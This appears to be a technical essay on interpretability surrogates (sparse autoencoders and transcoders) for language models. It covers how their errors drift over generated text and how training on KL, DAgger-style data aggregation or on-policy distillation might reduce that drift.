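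False alarms caused most of the damage. Llama correctly identified about 80% of inactive latents as inactive, but it marked the other 20% as active. This produced about 6,500 false alarms at each token, when only 32 latents should have been active. The adjustment removed many of these false alarms, but it also removed many of the latents that Llama had correctly identified as active.

Paulo and Belrose scored only next-token predictions on existing text. They rewrote a single MLP because they expected rewriting all of them to make the model unusable. Generating a 500-token answer would also take about 16 million ratings for this one layer, since each new token needs a rating for every latent. The rewritten layer did about as badly as no layer at all, so the generated text would mostly show how Pythia writes without that MLP.

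### A parallel from image generation

Image generators also feed their own output back in. In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) mainly examined FLUX.1 [schnell], which starts from random noise and refines it into a picture, here in four steps, each working on the result of the one before. They trained transcoders for the MLPs in the model's first 16 layers. When they edit a feature, its transcoder replaces the MLP at every step by default, while the rest of the model runs as usual. An error in the first step can therefore affect the other three, much as an early word affects the rest of a text.

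Their way of judging the results would also suit language models. In ten experiments, people compared edited and unedited images made from the same random seed, without knowing which was which, and chose from a list of answers fixed in advance. But the comparison measures the effect of the edit, so it doesn't isolate the damage from the transcoder. Generating an image in four steps with one MLP replaced is also a much milder test than generating a long answer with a fully spliced model.

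### What can be inferred without a drift curve

None of these studies plots KL against position on surrogate-written text in its main results. Such plots seem to be rare for models with autoencoders or transcoders in place, and there may be no published examples. Testers have to rely on fixed-text scores and task results, each of which supports only limited conclusions.

Fixed-text scores guarantee very little about a surrogate of this kind. The surrogate that Bushnaq and colleagues built added 0.23 nats per token with only its important subcomponents active. If its KL on the original's own text is similar, its sequence KL reaches 4 nats after about 17 tokens, and at that level the general bounds are almost uninformative. The quantized Llama model took 1,000 tokens to reach 4 nats. For text longer than a sentence, evidence that a sparse surrogate still matches the original therefore has to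 come from its rollouts.

Task results show that errors don't necessarily ruin a long answer, but not whether drift occurred. The missing 10% to 50% of the accuracy gain in the reasoning study and Llama's 20% on HumanEval could each come from errors at a constant rate or from errors that became more frequent as the answers grew longer. A surrogate with a high error rate from the first token can get the same score as one that gradually gets worse, but the first needs better reconstructions and the second needs training on the contexts it reaches by itself.

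Someone could settle this for the reasoning surrogate without training anything, because Hu and colleagues released their code and their trained transcoders. The surrogate and the original can each generate answers to the same problems, and both models can then score all the answers. Since answers can run to 13,000 tokens, even a slow rise in KL should be visible.

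## Training a surrogate to drift less

Standard training for an autoencoder or transcoder doesn't use the surrogate's predictions or any text the surrogate writes. Several groups have since trained interpretability surrogates on the surrogates' own predictions. The practice of training a model on its own output comes from robotics, and developers now often use it to train one language model to imitate another.

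### Training on predictions

Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, trained autoencoders without any reconstruction error. At each step, they ran the original model on a passage, ran it again with the autoencoder spliced in, and compared the next-token distributions. They kept the language model frozen and adjusted the autoencoder to minimise

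KL + φ‖*z*‖₁

where *z* lists how strongly each latent fires and φ sets the pressure toward sparsity. This is end-to-end training. A variant also penalises the distance between the surrogate's activations and the original's at every layer after the splice.

The table compares three autoencoders for the middle of GPT-2 small that damage its predictions by similar amounts.

| Training target | Active latents per token | Added loss (nats) |
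|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 69.4 | 0.145 |
| Output KL | 27.5 | 0.144 |
| Output KL and later activations | 36.8 | 0.125 |

With the same number of active latents, both end-to-end versions added less than 45% as much loss as the standard version. Giving the standard version twice the data or a larger dictionary didn't noticeably help. End-to-end training took 2 to 3.5 times as long.

The extra cost can be much higher in practice. Standard training can stop the language model at the layer of interest and reuse its activations for many autoencoders, while end-to-end training needs full passes through the model for each one. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, estimates that for six autoencoders at a middle layer, this can multiply the computation spent on running the language model by up to 48. He therefore trained on reconstruction as usual and added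 KL only for the last 25 million tokens:

loss = ½ (‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + α × KL)

The factor α changes with every batch to keep the two terms the same size. This short fine-tune reduced added loss by 20% to 50%. On Gemma 2 2B, it roughly matched or beat full end-to-end training in about half the time with 40, 80 or 160 active latents, but did worse with 20. Fine-tuning on KL alone gave almost the same added loss but much worse reconstruction.

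Both studies judged the autoencoders mainly by their scores on fixed text, with one spliced in at a time. Even a large improvement in that score may not keep the surrogate's rollouts close to the original's for long. For example, if the KL of the surrogate built from weight pieces were halved, its sequence KL would still reach 4 nats by about token 35, instead of about token 17.

### Adapting the language model

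Karvonen compared his fine-tune with a method that Chen, Engels and Tegmark proposed in 2025, which keeps the autoencoder and changes the language model around it. It uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adds the product of two narrow matrices to a weight matrix:

*W*′ = *W* + *BA*

If *W* has 2,000 rows and columns and the update has rank 16, training adjusts 64,000 numbers instead of 4 million. The surrogate is again trained to match the original model's predictions. On a set of published Gemma autoencoders, this training reduced the added loss by 30% to 55%.

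In Karvonen's tests, adapters throughout the model did slightly worse than fine-tuning the autoencoder, and adapters placed only after the splice did much worse. Several other small corrections each helped when used alone but added little after the fine-tune. A rank-2 update to the autoencoder gave more than half of the fine-tune's benefit. He concludes that standard training leaves a simple error that any of these methods can correct. If so, these methods won't do much to reduce the remaining error.

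Adapting the language model also changes what the surrogate explains. A latent now affects the output through weights that the original doesn't have, so a researcher who traces a refusal through those layers may find a path that exists only in the adapted copy. This matters less if the researcher plans to run the adapted surrogate in place of the original, because the explanation then describes the system in use. Even then, the adapters add computation that nobody has made interpretable.

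### Learning from one's own mistakes

All these methods train on text that the surrogate didn't write. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, addressed the same limitation in behavior cloning. Their algorithm, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), works as follows:

1. Record the expert's decisions and train a learner to copy them.
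2. Let the learner act, and record the situations it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what it would have done in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data and train a new learner on everything.
5. Repeat from step 2, then keep the learner that does best in validation.

In the early rounds, the expert can make some of the decisions in step 2, so that a poor learner doesn't fill the data with situations that a better one would never reach.

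Behavior cloning has a worst-case bound that grows with the square of the length. If a learner instead has an average error rate of ε in the situations it reaches by itself, then over *T* steps

learner's cost ≤ expert's cost + *uT*ε

Here *u* is the most that one wrong decision can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately. With 500 steps, an error rate of 0.001 and *u* = 1, the learner's extra cost is at most 0.5. If *u* is 500, the limit is 250, as in the quadratic bound. DAgger therefore helps most when the expert can recover from the learner's mistakes. After a surrogate writes "The door was open", the original can continue fluently, so *u* is small if the cost measures grammar. If every later sentence that assumes an open door counts as an error, *u* may be nearly as large as the number of sentences left.

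DAgger guarantees that at least one of the learners comes close to this bound after a number of rounds roughly proportional to *uT*. Here ε is the error of the best single learner on all the situations collected. A sparse surrogate may have a high error on these however long it trains, because its dictionary has to cover off-path prefixes as well as ordinary text. The proof also assumes that the loss is bounded and strongly convex (so it has a single minimum), and neither condition holds for a neural network trained on KL.

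### On-policy distillation

Distillation trains a student model to imitate a teacher. *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (Agarwal et al., 2023) describes a method in which the student writes a response and then trains to match the teacher's next-token distribution at each position in it. Unlike DAgger, on-policy distillation typically uses fresh responses at each step instead of keeping all the old ones.

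*Rethinking Knowledge Distillation for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) gives an extreme example of how a student can fail when it isn't trained on its own text. The teacher and student both fill in many masked tokens at once. The only valid texts are all *a*'s or all *b*'s, and the student matches the teacher perfectly on every partly masked version of them. When the student generates, it chooses several tokens separately and usually gets a mixture. It has never trained on mixtures, so its training doesn't constrain what it does next, and it may almost never produce a valid text. A model that writes one token at a time can't fail this way with zero loss, because the chain rule then makes its distribution over texts identical to the teacher's, but a spliced surrogate's loss never reaches zero.

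The results for ordinary language models are good. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* reports matching a reinforcement learning result on reasoning benchmarks with much less computation. According to McKay, in *Thinking Machines Claims 30x Cost Cut for Training AI Models*, the student reached 70% on AIME 2024 with 1,800 GPU hours, about a tenth of the computation that reinforcement learning used. That comparison provides little evidence about drift, since reinforcement learning also trains on a model's own output. The comparison with distillation on fixed text is more relevant, and Hugging Face's *distilling 100b models 40x faster with trl* cites two projects in which the on-policy version did better.

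LMSYS's *OPD Support in Miles* (2026) describes a case closer to that of a surrogate, because the student and the teacher came from the same 35-billion-parameter model. The student received no reward for correct answers, but it learned the teacher's shorter reasoning and maintained its performance.

### Reported failures

On-policy distillation usually minimises KL(student‖teacher), which is KL(*Q*‖*P*) for a surrogate. This loss gives only a weak correction when the student assigns a word far too little probability, because the training step on the word's logit depends on the slope of the loss. For the earlier surrogate that gave "red" a probability of 0.001 instead of 0.1, the slope is 0.099 for KL(*P*‖*Q*) but only 0.0047 for KL(*Q*‖*P*), so the usual loss pushes the word's probability back up about 21 times more weakly.

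*On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (2026) found a failure of this kind in Qwen3-4B. The task was to look up numbers in a memorised table and pass each result to the next step. A student trained with KL(*Q*‖*P*) followed the format perfectly but got most of the numbers wrong, for example writing 0135 instead of 8135. Training with KL(*P*‖*Q*) from the same teacher fixed the numbers. A surrogate with the same problem would produce convincing text with the wrong facts.

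The training itself can also fail. *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* (2026) reports runs across several models and tasks in which the loss stopped falling while the student was still far from the teacher. It also cites evidence that a teacher's guidance can be unreliable on text the student wrote. The original model has the same weakness when it guides a surrogate. If the surrogate writes a prefix that the original would almost never produce, the original's predictions are still the correct target for a faithful copy, but they may not lead back to a sensible answer.

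A surrogate can also score better on tasks while matching the original less closely. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) describes math experiments in which KL(*Q*‖*P*) beat KL(*P*‖*Q*) by an average of 2.45 points. In one setting, however, the student's predictions became overconfident and its responses far too long. These changes would be a new kind of drift in a surrogate, even if they might be acceptable in a model trained only to be better at math.

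The loss takes less computation if it uses only the probability of the token that the student wrote. *On Policy Distillation* (2026), a summary of research by Fu, Huang and colleagues, describes this version as surprisingly brittle on long tasks. The exact KL is less noisy, but the usual training step is still not equivalent to minimising sequence KL, because it treats the student's text as fixed. The step can improve bad predictions after "open", but it doesn't account for the possibility of avoiding them by writing "open" less often.

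### One step for a spliced surrogate

It is unclear whether anyone has trained an autoencoder or transcoder on text written by its own surrogate. Training on conversations written by the original, as McDougall and colleagues did for Gemma 3, still leaves out the surrogate's mistakes. For a model with transcoders in place of all its MLPs, one on-policy training step could look like this:

1. The surrogate writes responses to a batch of prompts at a temperature of 1, with every splice active.
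2. The original and the surrogate each process the finished responses, which gives *P* and *Q* at every position.
3. The researcher adds up the KL, a sparsity penalty and a reconstruction error for each transcoder.
4. The training program calculates how each transcoder's weights affect this total and adjusts only those weights.

The reconstruction error can use the DAgger idea inside the network. If *x̃* is the input that a transcoder receives in the surrogate, the original MLP can process the same input and supply a target:

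‖MLP(*x̃*) − TC(*x̃*)‖²

One method trains each transcoder to match what its MLP would output given the same distorted input, instead of correcting errors from the layers below. This may leave more error in the final output, because the MLP wouldn't have corrected those errors either.

On-policy training would take a moderate amount of computation by the standards of language model training. KL training on fixed text takes about as much computation as four forward passes, because it runs one through each model and then a backward pass equivalent to about two more. Generating text often takes three to five times as long as scoring it, so an on-policy step would take as long as about seven to nine passes, or roughly twice as long as a step on fixed text. Matching the length of Karvonen's 25-million-token fine-tune would require 62,500 responses of 400 tokens each. Slow experimental code for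 the spliced model would add to the training time.

The first trials should probably mix these responses with existing text. Training first on text from the teacher can fix some runs of ordinary on-policy distillation that would otherwise fail, and a surrogate already trained on fixed text would have a similar start. Using both directions of KL would also help keep the surrogate from losing words that the original might use.

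### The same output by another route

A transcoder can match an MLP's outputs without using the same mechanism. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, built a network small enough to show this exactly. It takes a list of numbers and returns their absolute values, using two neurons for each:

*y*ᵢ = ReLU(*x*ᵢ) + ReLU(−*x*ᵢ)

ReLU keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Olah trained a transcoder to imitate the network with as few active features as possible. On random inputs, the transcoder learned almost exactly the network's neurons.

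He then made one input, *p* = [1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …], appear in about 5% of the training data. The transcoder developed a new feature that fires on *p* and outputs *p*. Its ordinary features for the first three numbers shifted so that they no longer fired on *p*. This made the explanation sparser, with one active feature instead of three, but the explanation was false because the network processes each number separately and doesn't treat *p* specially.

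The difference appears when the input changes. Suppose the new feature outputs *p* multiplied by ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₃ − 2), and no other feature fires. The transcoder is then exactly right for the input *p*. If the first number in the input falls to 0.9, the network returns 0.9, 1 and 1, but the transcoder returns 0.9 for all three.

Olah found that such features appear only with both repeated data and pressure toward sparsity. Training on rollouts could add more repetition, since a surrogate's responses may contain stock phrases or loops. It is unknown whether this causes the same problem in a real language model, and Olah asks readers to treat his results as preliminary.

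An ordinary transcoder can depart from the original only to a limited extent, because it has to produce the correct result for its own layer in a single step. A surrogate with many transcoders therefore can't freely rearrange a long computation. Olah compares this to two sorting programs, which are probably running the same algorithm if they have the same contents in memory after every operation. The toy model shows that a single step can still contain a false mechanism.

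Training only on the final output lets the activations in between drift. Braun and colleagues' autoencoders trained on KL divergence alone predicted about as well as those also penalized for errors in later activations, but they reconstructed every later layer much worse, and their features differed greatly between random seeds. Adding the penalty brought reconstruction at later layers close to that of a standard autoencoder and made the features more consistent between seeds.

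Bushnaq and colleagues saw a similar pattern in transcoders for their small model. They matched each feature with the most similar one from a training run with another seed. The average similarity, where 1 means the same direction, was 0.81 for transcoders trained on reconstruction and 0.44 for those trained on KL. They are unsure how much this difference matters, because a network may have many equally faithful decompositions. Their stronger evidence is that KL-trained transcoders failed under a mismatched scoring protocol.

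Olah proposes training a transcoder to match both the MLP's output and how that output changes with the input. This removed the false feature from the toy model, though it left some of the other features slightly distorted. He doesn't recommend a perfect match in real models, where neurons that represent several things at once may produce small responses that aren't worth copying.

### Behavior as evidence about mechanism

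Braun and colleagues argue that training directly on the output is reasonable because a good explanation should account for as much of a network's performance as possible. That is a fair reason to use KL as one of the targets. But a surrogate can account for all of the original's performance on a set of texts and still use a different method, just as two different sorting programs can return the same list.

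Rollouts provide some evidence about mechanism because they take the surrogate into unfamiliar contexts, where two mechanisms that agreed on the training text may give different results. A surrogate that has never trained on its own output and still matches the original over thousands of tokens has passed a harder test than one that matches on web pages. Training on rollouts weakens this evidence because it adds those contexts to the training data. The surrogate may then match the original there because it has learned a separate correction for each kind of mistake. Its behavior has still improved, which is enough for someone who only wants to predict what the original will write.

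A surrogate used to support claims about mechanism has to predict the effect of a change inside the original. If one feature accounts for a refusal in the surrogate, weakening that feature's direction in the original's activations should reduce refusals by about as much as weakening the feature does in the surrogate. Researchers should keep some of these interventions out of training, because a surrogate could learn to match the ones it is trained on.
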